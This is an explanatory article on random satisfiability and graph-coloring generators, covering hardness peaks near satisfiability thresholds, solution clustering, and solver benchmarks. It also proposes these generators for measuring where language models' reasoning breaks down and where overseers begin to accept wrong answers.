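# Tunable hardness problem generators for testing AI reasoning and oversight

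## Problem generators and the two questions asked of them

A tunable hardness generator is a program that produces new puzzles on demand, with settings that make them easier or harder. The puzzles are usually logical formulas to satisfy or graphs to color, two families that computer scientists have studied for decades. A user picks a size and a density (roughly, how many constraints apply to each unknown), and the program generates a random puzzle with those settings.

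Researchers who test AI systems would like to use such a program to answer two questions: where a model's reasoning fails, and where an overseer's checking fails. If a language model solves small, loosely constrained puzzles but fails on larger or tighter ones, a tester can raise the settings step by step to find where it starts to fail. People increasingly rely on AI output that they could not easily have produced themselves, and a person or another model has to decide whether to accept it. Raising the same settings might show where that overseer can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

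Most AI tests are fixed lists of questions, which become less useful over time. The questions and their answers circulate on the web and end up in the text that developers use to train new models. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the test can no longer rank them or measure further progress. Some tests were also faulty from the start. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, cite audits of well-known tests in which correcting ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys changed the scores and sometimes the ranking of models.

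A generator avoids the leak of individual questions by drawing from a very large number of possible ones. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 million possible three-part constraints, and so more than 10^1,500 different formulas with 400 constraints each. A model will almost certainly not have seen a newly generated formula before, though it may well have been trained on others of the same kind. If the test becomes saturated because models solve every formula with 100 variables, a tester can generate formulas with 200.

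### Satisfiability, with a formula small enough to solve by hand

The Boolean satisfiability problem concerns variables that can each be true or false. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables of which at least one must hold. A CNF formula (the letters stand for conjunctive normal form) requires all its clauses to hold at once. Here is one with four variables, a, b, c and d, and six clauses:

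1. a or b or c
2. not a, or b, or d
3. not b, or c, or d
4. a, or not c, or not d
5. not a, or not b, or not d
6. not a, or not c, or d

One way to solve it is to guess values and follow the consequences. If a is true, clauses 1 and 4 hold. If b is also true, the other two entries in clause 5 are false, so d must be false, and clause 6 then requires c to be false. But clause 3 requires b to be false or one of c and d to be true, so the guess about b must be reversed. With a true and b false, clause 2 requires d to be true, and every clause then holds whatever the value of c.

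The result, say a true, b false, c true and d true, is a witness, which is a solution that anyone can check directly. Here, they only need to find one entry that holds in each of the six lines. Because a witness exists, the verdict on the formula is SAT. The other verdict is UNSAT, meaning that no assignment satisfies the formula.

Of the 16 assignments to four variables, five satisfy these six clauses. Three more clauses rule out all five: "not a, or b, or not d", "a, or not c, or d" and "a, or not b, or c". The resulting nine-clause formula is UNSAT, which no single assignment can show. To verify it, a reader has to check all 16 assignments or follow a refutation, which is a proof that no solution exists.

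Adding clauses to a formula can only remove solutions, so whether it has any depends partly on its density, α, which is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. In the four-variable example, α was 1.5 with six clauses and 2.25 with nine. A generator for random formulas with three entries per clause takes the number of variables, n, and a value of α, then draws αn clauses. For each clause, it picks three different variables at random and negates each with probability one half. Four variables are too few to show a regular pattern, but large random formulas go from almost always SAT to almost never SAT around a particular density, called the satisfiability threshold.

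### Two kinds of solver

The hand calculation was a small case of backtracking search, and most modern solvers build on that method. The solver sets a variable, derives whatever the clauses then force, and continues until it finds a solution or hits a dead end, called a conflict. The important refinement is clause learning, in which the solver works out which of its choices caused a conflict and adds a new clause that rules out that combination. In the example, clauses 3 and 6 together imply "not a, or not b, or d", since the c term must be false in one of them. Combining that with clause 5 removes d in the same way and leaves "not a, or not b". Once the solver adds this clause to the formula, it never again tries setting both a and b to true, whatever the values of the other variables. In a formula with thousands of variables, one learned clause can rule out an enormous part of the search.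 The solver can also jump back over several choices at once if the recent ones had nothing to do with the conflict. Given enough time and memory, this method, conflict-driven clause learning, always determines whether a formula is SAT or UNSAT. If it is UNSAT, the learned clauses eventually produce a contradiction. Researchers often measure a solver's work on an instance by its conflict count.

Local search starts with a random complete assignment, which will usually violate some clauses. It then repeatedly picks a violated clause and flips one variable in it, without working out forced consequences. WalkSAT, a well-known version, usually flips the variable that breaks the fewest satisfied clauses, but sometimes picks one at random to avoid getting stuck. If all four variables in the six-clause formula start as false, only clause 1 fails. Flipping a would break clause 2, and flipping b would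 break clause 3, but flipping c breaks nothing, so one flip gives a solution. Local search can be very quick on large formulas that have solutions, but it can never return UNSAT, because a solution may still exist after a million flips have failed to find one.

The strongest programs rely mainly on clause learning and sometimes add a little local search. *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), a report from the solver research group SAtRes, describes a winning parallel entry that ran mostly clause-learning threads, with a few local-search threads for hard-to-find solutions. The winner of the 2026 competition's main track combines the clause-learning solver Kissat with a tool that exploits symmetries, and it solved 276 inputs within 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026).

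### Graph coloring

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by an edge. Coloring a graph means giving each node one of a fixed number of colors so that no two joined nodes have the same color. Mapmakers face this problem when bordering countries must have different colors.

A graph has five nodes, A to E, joined in a ring (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A), with one extra edge between A and C. Two colors are not enough to color it, because A, B and C are all neighbors of one another. Three colors are enough if A and D are red, B and E are green, and C is blue. That coloring is a witness, and checking it takes six comparisons, one per edge. Adding the edges A–D and B–D makes A, B, C and D all neighbors of one another, so they need four different colors and no three-coloring exists.

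The density of a graph, written c, is the average number of neighbors per node. The two extra edges raised it from 2.4 to 3.2. A random generator takes the number of nodes and a value of c, then places the corresponding number of edges at random.

Coloring puzzles translate easily into formulas. For the original five-node graph, the formula has 15 variables, one for each pairing of a node with a color ("A is red", "A is green" and so on). Five clauses require each node to have at least one color. Another 18, one for each pairing of the six edges with the three colors, prevent the two ends of an edge from sharing a color. The 23 clauses together are SAT exactly when the graph has a three-coloring, so a solver for formulas can also color graphs.

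### NP-completeness and typical hardness

Translations of this kind underlie the standard theory of hard problems. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Satisfiability and three-coloring are both in NP, since checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the clauses or edges. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

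Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) showed that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, a question about logical formulas. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem in NP is called NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it. Richard Karp recounts in *P Versus NP* that the technique introduced in his 1972 paper on reductions between combinatorial problems has since been used to show that thousands of other problems are NP-complete. Three-coloring is one of them. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), still expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

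A generator of satisfiability puzzles can produce mostly easy ones even though satisfiability is NP-complete. When it is set to half as many clauses as variables, for example, almost all of its puzzles are trivial. NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every proposed fast algorithm fails or runs slowly on some formulas, but NP-completeness does not establish which formulas these are or how often a random draw will produce one. Typical hardness, by contrast, is the work that a particular solver needs on most of the instances that a particular generator draws, at a stated size and density. It has to be measured, or derived for that solver and that distribution.

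SAT shows this distinction in practice. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the problem's reputation as the embodiment of worst-case hardness with its everyday use as a tool for solving other problems. Fortnow argues in the same post that P could differ from NP even if solvers and neural networks handle the instances people care about well. P could also equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

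Something close to that second possibility happened in October 2026. Since 1999, many theorists had relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for three-entry clauses with n variables needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) did so independently. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. As n grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but the bound is still far from polynomial.

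In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice. Although a major worst-case belief fell, the formulas that a generator draws are as hard for working solvers as they were before.

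### Reasoning models and overseers

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps, usually in writing, before it answers.

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a kind of search in which each step depends on the state reached so far and the process stops when that state meets a goal. Puzzles like these test reasoning in this sense because solving them requires such a search. The number of steps cannot be fixed in advance. In the six-clause formula, for example, the solver had to reach a dead end before choosing to make b false. A standard network has a fixed depth, which limits how much of this search it can do in a single pass. Writing out steps loosens the limit because the model can record a partial result and build on it. In an idealized analysis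 that Nwadike and colleagues cite, a network that may write t steps can reproduce any computation of t steps. Real models fall short of this ideal, and testers can use a generator to lengthen the required search gradually.

Nwadike and colleagues also warn that a correct final answer is weak evidence of reasoning. The warning applies to bare verdicts, since random guessing scores 50% on an even mix of SAT and UNSAT formulas. Asking for a witness is much stricter, because a random assignment satisfies 400 random three-entry clauses with a probability below one in 10^23. Even so, a valid witness shows only that the model found a solution, not whether it searched in its own text or called a solver.

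An overseer is the person or model that must accept or reject another system's answer. The difficulty of this job depends heavily on what the overseer receives. Checking an assignment for a 400-clause formula takes 400 short checks, which is tedious but requires no insight. If the overseer receives only the word "UNSAT", the options are to repeat the search, follow a refutation or take the answer on trust. The difficulty of checking is thus separate from the difficulty of solving, which also differs between classical solvers and language models. A formula that a classical solver solves in a fraction of a second may require long and error-prone work from a language model reasoning in text.

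The basic measure of an overseer's performance is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts. Experimenters also need to measure the share of right answers that the overseer rejects, because an overseer who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless. Both measurements require someone to know which answers are right independently of the overseer, and for a long research argument or a large piece of software, often no one does. With a generated puzzle, the experimenter can know the correct answer from the start, and so can count the overseer's mistakes even on instances the overseer cannot solve.

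## The hardness peak in random satisfiability and graph coloring

Adding constraints to a generated puzzle does not always make it harder. Backtracking solvers solve random formulas of a fixed size quickly when there are few clauses per variable, slow down enormously in a fairly narrow range of densities, and speed up again beyond it. Researchers call this the easy-hard-easy pattern. In 3-SAT, where each clause has three entries, the hardness peak lies close to the satisfiability threshold, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Random graph coloring has a similar peak.

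### The recipe and the early experiments

Most experiments on 3-SAT follow the recipe that Mitchell, Selman and Levesque used in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992). For n variables and a clause density of α, the experimenter draws αn clauses without checking for repeated clauses. Each clause contains three different random variables, each negated with probability one half. With 200 variables and a density of 4.27, this produces 854 clauses out of about 10.5 million possible ones. The recipe does not determine whether the resulting formula is satisfiable, so the experimenter has to run a solver to find out.

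The fixed clause length matters. An older kind of generator includes each variable and each negated variable in a clause with a small probability, so clauses vary in length. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, ran a backtracking solver on 100-variable formulas of this kind. At every density, the median formula needed at most nine branches of search.

*Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) drew attention to the easy-hard-easy pattern a year before the 3-SAT recipe became known. Earlier researchers had found random graphs almost always easy to color, even though coloring is NP-complete. Cheeseman and colleagues suspected that trivial cases were obscuring the hard ones, so they first simplified each graph with rules that require no guessing. In three-coloring, for example, they could remove any node with fewer than three neighbors,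 because a color would always be left for it. They then ran a backtracking search that always colored the node with the fewest available colors next. For both three and four colors, the search effort rose sharply around the density at which colorings stop existing.

Their samples were small, with about five graphs averaged for each point on the curve showing the probability that a coloring exists. The curve had no points inside the transition because those runs took too much computation. Their three-color peak, at about 5.4 neighbors per node, applies only to simplified graphs. Removing sparsely connected nodes raises the average number of neighbors, so the figure is not comparable with the threshold of about 4.69 for ordinary random graphs.

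Mitchell and colleagues found the same pattern in 3-SAT. They counted the recursive calls of a simple backtracking solver on formulas with up to 50 variables. The count peaked near density 4.3, in the same range where the share of satisfiable formulas dropped from nearly all to nearly none. They conjectured that every reasonable solver would show the same pattern. *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas* (Larrabee and Tsuji, 1992) tested the conjecture with two very different solvers, one of which came from a system for finding faults in computer chips. On formulas with 170 variables, that solver took under 10 seconds on average at densities of 2 and 8, and almost 45 minutes around 4.3. Adding ten variables roughly doubled the longest average time.

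*Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT* (Crawford and Auton, 1996) reports the most detailed early measurements, based on several million generated formulas. It measures work in branch points, the places where the solver had to try both values of a variable. With 200 variables, none of the million formulas tested at each density from 1.8 to 3.0 needed more than about 70 branch points. The average was about 1,270 near the threshold and fell to 8 at density 10.

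The number of branch points also grows with formula size at a rate that depends on density. Near the threshold, it doubled with every 19.5 extra variables, while at density 10 it doubled with every 68. High-density formulas are therefore easy only compared with those near the threshold. At density 10, formulas with 1,000 variables averaged about 26,000 branch points, a number that takes fewer than 300 variables near the threshold.

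The peak persists with newer solvers. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ran the clause-learning solver MiniSat on formulas with 75 variables, and its median number of guesses again peaked near the threshold. Random formulas near the threshold are also far harder than most industrial problems of the same size. Kautz and Selman noted in 2003 that solvers routinely handled hardware-verification problems with up to a million variables, whereas proving one hard random formula with 700 variables UNSAT had taken about 25 days of computing.

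### Why the work peaks

A backtracking search forms a tree. Each guess splits the search into two branches, and a branch ends when the solver reaches a solution or a conflict. The solver's work depends on how many branches it has to follow and how deep they are.

At low density there are many solutions. Most guesses leave plenty of them available, so the solver can usually reach one without backtracking.

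At high density there are usually no solutions, but the search reaches conflicts early. A variable appears in 3α clauses on average, and setting it makes its entry false in about half of them, leaving those clauses with only two entries that can still be true. At density 10, a single guess shortens about 15 clauses, compared with about six near the threshold. The next few guesses reduce some of these clauses to one entry, which forces further values, and the forced values soon contradict each other. In Crawford and Auton's runs at density 10, eight branch points correspond to a tree about three guesses deep, even though the formula has 200 variables.

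Near the threshold, solutions are few or absent, yet the constraints are too loose to expose a bad guess quickly. The 1,270 branch points that Crawford and Auton measured there correspond to a tree about ten guesses deep, and each extra level doubles its size. Cheeseman and colleagues saw the same thing when they watched their coloring procedure. It would build an assignment that failed only when nearly complete, then back up, sometimes all the way to the start. (In the range just below the threshold, solutions also gather into separate clusters, which makes them harder to find.)

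UNSAT formulas are more reliably hard than SAT ones, since the solver must rule out every branch. Among 100,000 formulas near the threshold, Crawford and Auton found that the easiest UNSAT formula took 305 branch points, while one SAT formula took only 9, presumably because the solver happened to guess well.

*On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* explains that a backtracking search that closes every branch on an UNSAT formula amounts to a refutation in the resolution system, in which each step combines two clauses into a new one. The search therefore cannot finish in fewer steps than the shortest resolution refutation has. Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues, in *Random 3-SAT* (2003), cite a proof that the shortest refutations grow exponentially with n at densities above 5.2, so they prefer to call the pattern easy-hard-less-hard.

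Coarfa and colleagues also found that the pattern depends on the solver more than Mitchell and colleagues had conjectured. They increased the number of variables at fixed densities and looked for the density at which median running time switched from polynomial to exponential growth. This was about 3.8 for GRASP, an early clause-learning solver, and near 3 for CPLEX, a commercial program that treats the formula as a set of linear inequalities. For CUDD, which builds a compact diagram of all solutions at once, running time already grew exponentially at 0.5 and had no peak near the satisfiability threshold. The hardness peak therefore depends on the solver as well as the formulas, while the threshold depends only on the formulas. The peak is well established for solvers that search by guessing and backtracking, but extending it to a very different kind of problem solver, such as a language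 model, requires separate evidence.

### Counting solutions on average

A short calculation gives a rough location for the threshold. Fix one assignment to the n variables and draw a random clause. The clause fails only if all three of its entries are false, which has probability 1/8, so the assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. The m clauses are independent, and the assignment satisfies all of them with probability $(7/8)^m$. There are $2^n$ assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

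$$E = 2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m = \left(2 \cdot \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha}\right)^n.$$

When α is above $\ln 2 / \ln(8/7)$, or about 5.19, the quantity in the outer brackets is below one, so E shrinks toward zero as n grows. Every SAT formula has at least one solution, so the probability that a formula is SAT cannot exceed E, the average number of solutions. Almost all large formulas are therefore UNSAT above 5.19. Mathematicians call this a first-moment bound because it uses only the average.

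The accepted threshold is much lower, at about 4.267. Between the two densities, a tiny minority of formulas have so many solutions that they keep the average high. With 1,000 variables at density 4.5, the expected number of solutions is about 10^40, yet almost every formula has none.

Solutions pile up in this way because a formula that has one solution usually has many. Flipping one variable in a solution gives another solution unless some clause depends on that variable alone. A satisfied clause can have seven patterns of true and false entries, three of which have exactly one true entry, so on average $3\alpha/7$ clauses depend on each variable alone. At density 4.5 that is 1.93, and the chance that a given variable has no such clause is $e^{-1.93}$, or about one in seven. In a formula with 1,000 variables, about 145 can each be flipped on their own, and many can be flipped together.

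The bound improves if we count only the solutions in which switching any single variable from false to true would break a clause. Every satisfiable formula has at least one, because we can start from any solution and keep switching variables from false to true until no further switch is possible without breaking a clause. In the expected count, a true variable contributes 1 and a false variable contributes the probability that some clause prevents it from switching, so the factor 2 in the formula above becomes $2 - e^{-3\alpha/7}$. The expected number then falls below one at a density of about 4.667, which removes more than half of the gap. Kirousis and colleagues published a bound of this kind in 1998.

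The same argument applies to three-coloring. A graph with n nodes and average degree c has cn/2 edges, and under any given coloring, a random edge joins two differently colored nodes with probability at most about 2/3. The expected number of three-colorings is therefore at most about $3^n (2/3)^{cn/2}$, which falls below one at c = 5.42. This bound is also too high, since the accepted threshold is near 4.69. The gap arises because a graph with one coloring tends to have many, as a node whose neighbors use only one color can switch between the other two.

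### What mathematicians have proved

The sudden switch from SAT to UNSAT resembles a phase transition, such as water freezing. According to *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008), this resemblance revived research connecting physics and computer science. The best estimates of the thresholds come from the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics that works out how one variable behaves by imagining the system without it. *Phase Transitions and Computational Difficulty in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2007) reviews its use on graph coloring. The method does not prove its estimates, but its figure of 4.267 for 3-SAT agrees well with experiment. Crawford and Auton had projected a limit of 4.258 from formulas with up to 300 variables.

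Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the switch is abrupt. For each clause length there is a density α(n), which may depend on the number of variables n. As n grows, the probability that a random formula is satisfiable approaches one if its density is any fixed amount below α(n), and zero if its density is any fixed amount above. Friedgut left open whether α(n) converges to a constant.

Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun settled that question in 2015 for all sufficiently long clauses, and showed that the limit matches physicists' prediction. Long clauses are easier to analyze because the average number of solutions gives a better estimate of the threshold. With k entries per clause, the first-moment bound is close to $2^k \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, and the true threshold is only about half a clause per variable lower. With ten entries, the values are roughly 709.4 and 708.9. The proof does not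 cover clauses with three entries.

For 3-SAT, mathematicians have instead proved lower and upper bounds on the threshold. They usually prove a lower bound by showing that a simple algorithm solves almost all formulas up to a given density. Upper bounds come from refined counts like the one above. When Larrabee and Tsuji wrote in 1992, the proved range was 1.63 to about 5.2. By 2009 it had narrowed to between 3.52 and 4.49. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the 3-SAT value as a consensus from experiment and analysis.

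Formulas with two entries per clause (2-SAT) are the exception. Larrabee and Tsuji credit Goerdt, and independently Chvátal and Reed, with proving that the 2-SAT threshold is exactly 1.

| Problem | Density where the average number of solutions falls below one | Threshold | Proved range for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-SAT | 2.41 | 1 | exactly 1 |
| 3-SAT | 5.19 | about 4.267 | 3.52 to 4.49 |
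| 3-coloring | 5.42 | about 4.69 | 4.03 to 4.94 |

The densities are clauses per variable for the first two problems and average neighbors per node for the third.

### Small formulas blur and shift the peak

These thresholds describe the limit of very large instances, so a tester who sets a generator to 4.267 for small formulas will miss the middle of the transition. In Crawford and Auton's data, half of the formulas were SAT at a density of 4.27 with 200 variables and about 4.6 with 20 variables. With three variables, only eight clauses are possible and each rules out one of the eight assignments, so a formula is UNSAT only once all eight clauses have been drawn. The probability of this reaches one half after around 19 random draws, which is a density above 6.

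The transition is also much more gradual at small sizes. Raising the density by 0.1 near the halfway point lowered the share of satisfiable formulas by about 5 percentage points with 20 variables and by about 30 with 200.

Even experienced researchers have drawn overly strong conclusions from small formulas. Larrabee and Tsuji found that at density 4.2 about 68% of formulas were satisfiable at every size they tried, from 50 to 170 variables, and concluded that the threshold was very close to 4.2. Crawford and Auton repeated the measurement with more formulas and a wider range of sizes. They found that the share at 4.2 fell slightly until about 100 variables and then rose, as it should if the threshold lies above 4.2. The share had looked constant because two effects nearly cancelled as size increased. The halfway point moved down toward 4.2, which lowered the share, while the curve got steeper,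 which raised it.

Tests of language models often use formulas smaller than any of these. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) used formulas with one to ten variables and reported that accuracy dropped around the threshold. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, so a classical solver could try them all. At that size, the point where half the formulas are satisfiable has to be measured on the formulas themselves, and a peak in a solver's work is weak evidence of the exponential growth that makes large formulas hard.

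### Rare, very hard formulas at low density

Typical and worst-case search effort can peak at different densities. Gent and Walsh generated 100,000 formulas with 50 variables at each of a range of densities and solved them with the same stripped-down backtracking procedure that Mitchell and colleagues had used. The worst formula took 1,238 branches at density 4.5, where the median formula was hardest, but 98,996 at density 2.0, where every formula they generated was satisfiable and nearly all were trivial. They report that Hogg and Williams found the same pattern in graph coloring, where the hardest graphs were sparse and lay in an otherwise easy region. Gent and Walsh (1996) later found similar behavior in several other classes of formula.

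Solver times have a heavy tail when extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the average. Coarfa and colleagues observed this with the GRASP solver between densities 3.8 and 4.26, where mean running times were well above the medians.

Gent and Walsh traced one extreme case in detail, a SAT formula with 100 variables from the generator with varying clause lengths. Their solver spent about a week and 350 million branches on it. The first guess was wrong and left an UNSAT remainder, and the solver used all but one of those branches to prove that the remainder had no solution. When Gent and Walsh shuffled the clauses and renamed the variables, which leaves the underlying problem unchanged, the solver found a solution on its first branch in more than half of the versions. A solver that happened to pick the right variables could also refute the remainder in only two branches.

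Most of the difficulty in that case therefore came from an unlucky pairing of solver and formula. Choosing variables better makes such pairings much rarer. Crawford and Auton's solver, which picks variables by how many consequences they would force, found no hard formulas at low density in a million attempts at each setting, although Crawford and Auton thought some might appear at larger sizes. Restarting also helps. Cheeseman and colleagues had already suggested running many randomized copies of a search in parallel, and modern clause-learning solvers routinely restart their searches.

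The median is a safer summary of hardness at a given setting than the mean. Density is a poor guide to how hard any single formula is, and the number of conflicts a solver hits on it is more informative. But that count comes from one solver's run, and Gent and Walsh's shuffled copies show that it can change a lot even when the problem stays the same.

### A threshold without hardness

Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that every NP-complete problem has a phase transition, and that problems in P either have none or have one only at a fixed small size. They had found no phase boundary in 2-SAT, which seemed to fit the conjecture. The proof that 2-SAT has a threshold at density 1 contradicts the part about P, because 2-SAT is in P and a solver can solve every instance in time proportional to its length.

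If one entry of a two-entry clause is false, the other must be true. The method turns the formula into a network by drawing an arrow for each of these consequences. The clause "a or b" gives one arrow from "a is false" to "b is true" and another from "b is false" to "a is true". The formula is UNSAT exactly when, for some variable, the arrows lead from "true" to "false" and back again, which can be checked without guessing.

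The same arrows explain where the threshold lies. Each value a solver sets forces α others on average. Below density 1, these chains die out. Above it, they tend to spread through the whole formula, and some eventually contradict a value set earlier in the chain. The change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is as abrupt as in 3-SAT, but a tester who set a 2-SAT generator to its threshold would get a mixture of SAT and UNSAT formulas that are all easy for a classical solver.

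## Why solutions become hard to find before they run out

Random 4-SAT formulas, which have four entries per clause, almost always have solutions up to a density of about 9.93, but solvers stop finding them at lower densities. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, estimated where this happens for several solvers on large formulas. The best, a form of local search, reached about 9.8, while the neural network NeuroSAT reached 8.1 at most. Physicists and mathematicians have tried to explain such gaps by how the solutions are arranged, which changes considerably before the solutions run out.

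### How the set of solutions breaks up

The distance between two assignments is the number of variables on which they differ. At low density, nearly all solutions of a large formula form one connected cluster. Any of them can be reached from any other by changing only a few variables at a time, and every assignment along the way is also a solution.

At a density called the clustering threshold, this mass of solutions splits into clusters, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Small steps still connect the solutions within a cluster, but solutions in different clusters differ on a fixed fraction of the variables. Gamarnik (2021) explains in *The Overlap Gap Property* that any path between two clusters passes through assignments that violate a number of clauses proportional to the size of the formula. A local search that has settled near one cluster would have to undo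 much of its progress to reach another.

Further clauses eliminate whole clusters. Above the condensation threshold, a few large clusters hold most of the remaining solutions. Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues, in *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, located both thresholds for formulas with four or more entries per clause. Their values are unproved estimates from the cavity method. Skenderi and colleagues list these densities for the four problems they tested:

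| Problem | Clustering | Condensation | Satisfiability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 |
| 4-SAT | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.931 |
| 3-coloring | 4 | 4 | 4.687 |
| 5-coloring | 12.837 | 13.23 | 13.669 |

Condensation affects algorithms that estimate each variable separately. Belief propagation, for example, passes messages between neighboring variables and clauses to estimate the share of solutions in which each variable is true. The estimates are good as long as variables far apart in the formula are nearly independent, and at condensation they no longer are. Krzakala and colleagues tested this on 4-SAT by repeatedly fixing the variable with the most lopsided estimate and then recalculating. The procedure still found a solution in roughly 40% of attempts at density 9.5, which is past clustering but below condensation, and it failed at 9.7, which is past condensation.

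Another obstacle is freezing. A variable is frozen in a cluster if it has the same value in every solution in that cluster. *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling* (Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues, 2025) explains that clusters with many frozen variables are hard to enter because a solver must set every one of those variables correctly. Suppose a solver sets each frozen variable correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It will get 1,000 of them right about once in 23,000 attempts, and 10,000 with probability about 10^-44. Some researchers have therefore conjectured that algorithms must fail once a large share of the variables in every cluster are frozen.

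The table also shows why 3-SAT and 3-coloring behave differently. Their clustering and condensation thresholds coincide, so there is no stage with a great many clusters of comparable weight, and a few clusters dominate as soon as the solutions separate. Krzakala and colleagues attribute this to a different kind of transition, a local instability in which the effect of a small disturbance at one variable no longer dies out with distance. Classical algorithms solve typical 3-SAT formulas quite close to the satisfiability threshold. Skenderi and colleagues consider the problems with more entries or colors the harder test and object that most earlier work on neural solvers used only 3-SAT and 3-coloring.

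### Reading an algorithmic threshold from crossing curves

An algorithmic threshold is the density above which a particular algorithm stops finding solutions to large instances, even where solutions exist. Experiments can't use infinitely large instances, so researchers run the algorithm at several sizes and plot a curve for each size showing the share of instances solved at each density. The curves fall as density rises, more steeply for larger instances. Larger instances are solved more often than smaller ones below the threshold and less often above it, so the curves cross there.

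Angelini and colleagues did this for simulated annealing, which proposes random flips and accepts many harmful ones at first, then fewer. On 3-SAT, when running time grew as the square of the number of variables, the curves crossed at a density of 4.031. Quadrupling the running time at every size moved the crossing to 4.045, and letting running time grow as the cube moved it to 4.11. On 4-SAT, going from cubic to fourth-power time brought no further gain, as the estimates of 9.665 and 9.650 were equal within the margin of error. An algorithmic threshold therefore depends on the running time allowed as well as on the algorithm.

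Both 4-SAT figures lie above the clustering and condensation thresholds, each of which researchers had at one time proposed as the limit for algorithms. Angelini and colleagues explain that these predictions assumed solvers were equally likely to reach any solution. Annealing evidently tends to reach a minority of unusual solutions that remain accessible after the typical ones have become isolated.

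The curves do not always cross within the range an experiment covers. Curves that keep shifting to lower densities as instances grow give only an upper bound on the threshold, and curves that keep shifting to higher densities give only a lower bound.

Running times show the same change more directly. Skenderi and colleagues ran a local search for 5-colorings, with no time limit, on graphs built to have at least one. They measured running time in rounds, each with as many attempted changes as there are nodes. At 12.5 neighbors per node, the typical number of rounds leveled off as graphs grew. At 13.0, it grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes. At 13.5, where random graphs still have colorings, it grew faster than any polynomial. According to the fitted curves, going from 1,000 to 10,000 nodes multiplies the number of rounds by about 8 at 13.0 neighbors per node and by more than 100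 billion at 13.5.

### A benchmark of classical and neural solvers

Skenderi and colleagues built their benchmark to compare neural and classical solvers on instances known to be hard. It covers 3-SAT at densities from 3 to 5, 4-SAT from 8 to 10, 3-coloring from 3.32 to 4.94 and 5-coloring from 9.9 to 13.5. The main test set has instances with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 variables or nodes. It contains 42,000 instances for 3-SAT, 21,000 for 4-SAT and 20,000 for each coloring problem. Separate training sets use the same sizes. Further test instances have 512 to 16,384 variables or nodes, far more than any in the training sets.

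The strongest classical solver was Focused Metropolis Search, a relative of WalkSAT. It picks a random variable from a violated clause, and the more a flip would increase the number of violated clauses, the less likely it is to flip that variable. The others were simulated annealing and two related message-passing methods that fix variables one at a time: belief propagation for coloring and survey propagation for formulas.

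The neural solvers were graph neural networks, which are much smaller and more specialized than language models. Each node of a graph holds a list of numbers, and the network repeatedly updates this list by applying a learned rule to the neighbors' numbers. In NeuroSAT, the nodes represent clauses, variables and negated variables. QuerySAT also generates an assignment in every round and receives a measure of how badly that assignment violates the clauses. For coloring, Skenderi and colleagues used rPI-GNN, which fits its weights from scratch for each graph, so it needs no training set. They ran all the networks for longer on larger instances.

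The scores below are the percentage of solvable instances that were solved. In each cell, the first number is for sizes up to 256 and the second is for sizes 512 and 1,024.

| Solver | 3-SAT | 4-SAT | 3-coloring | 5-coloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused Metropolis Search | >99.9 / 99.8 | 95.2 / 98.6 | >99.9 / 99.1 | 80.7 / 97.6 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 / 95.3 | 82.6 / 81.3 | 90.3 / 72.8 | 74.5 / 74.7 |
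| QuerySAT | 92.4 / 89.6 | 66.6 / 60.0 | 63.2 / 21.6 | 39.3 / 21.8 |
| NeuroSAT | 84.5 / 71.1 | 47.5 / 15.3 | – | – |
| rPI-GNN | – | – | 92.5 / 69.9 | 68.7 / 61.5 |

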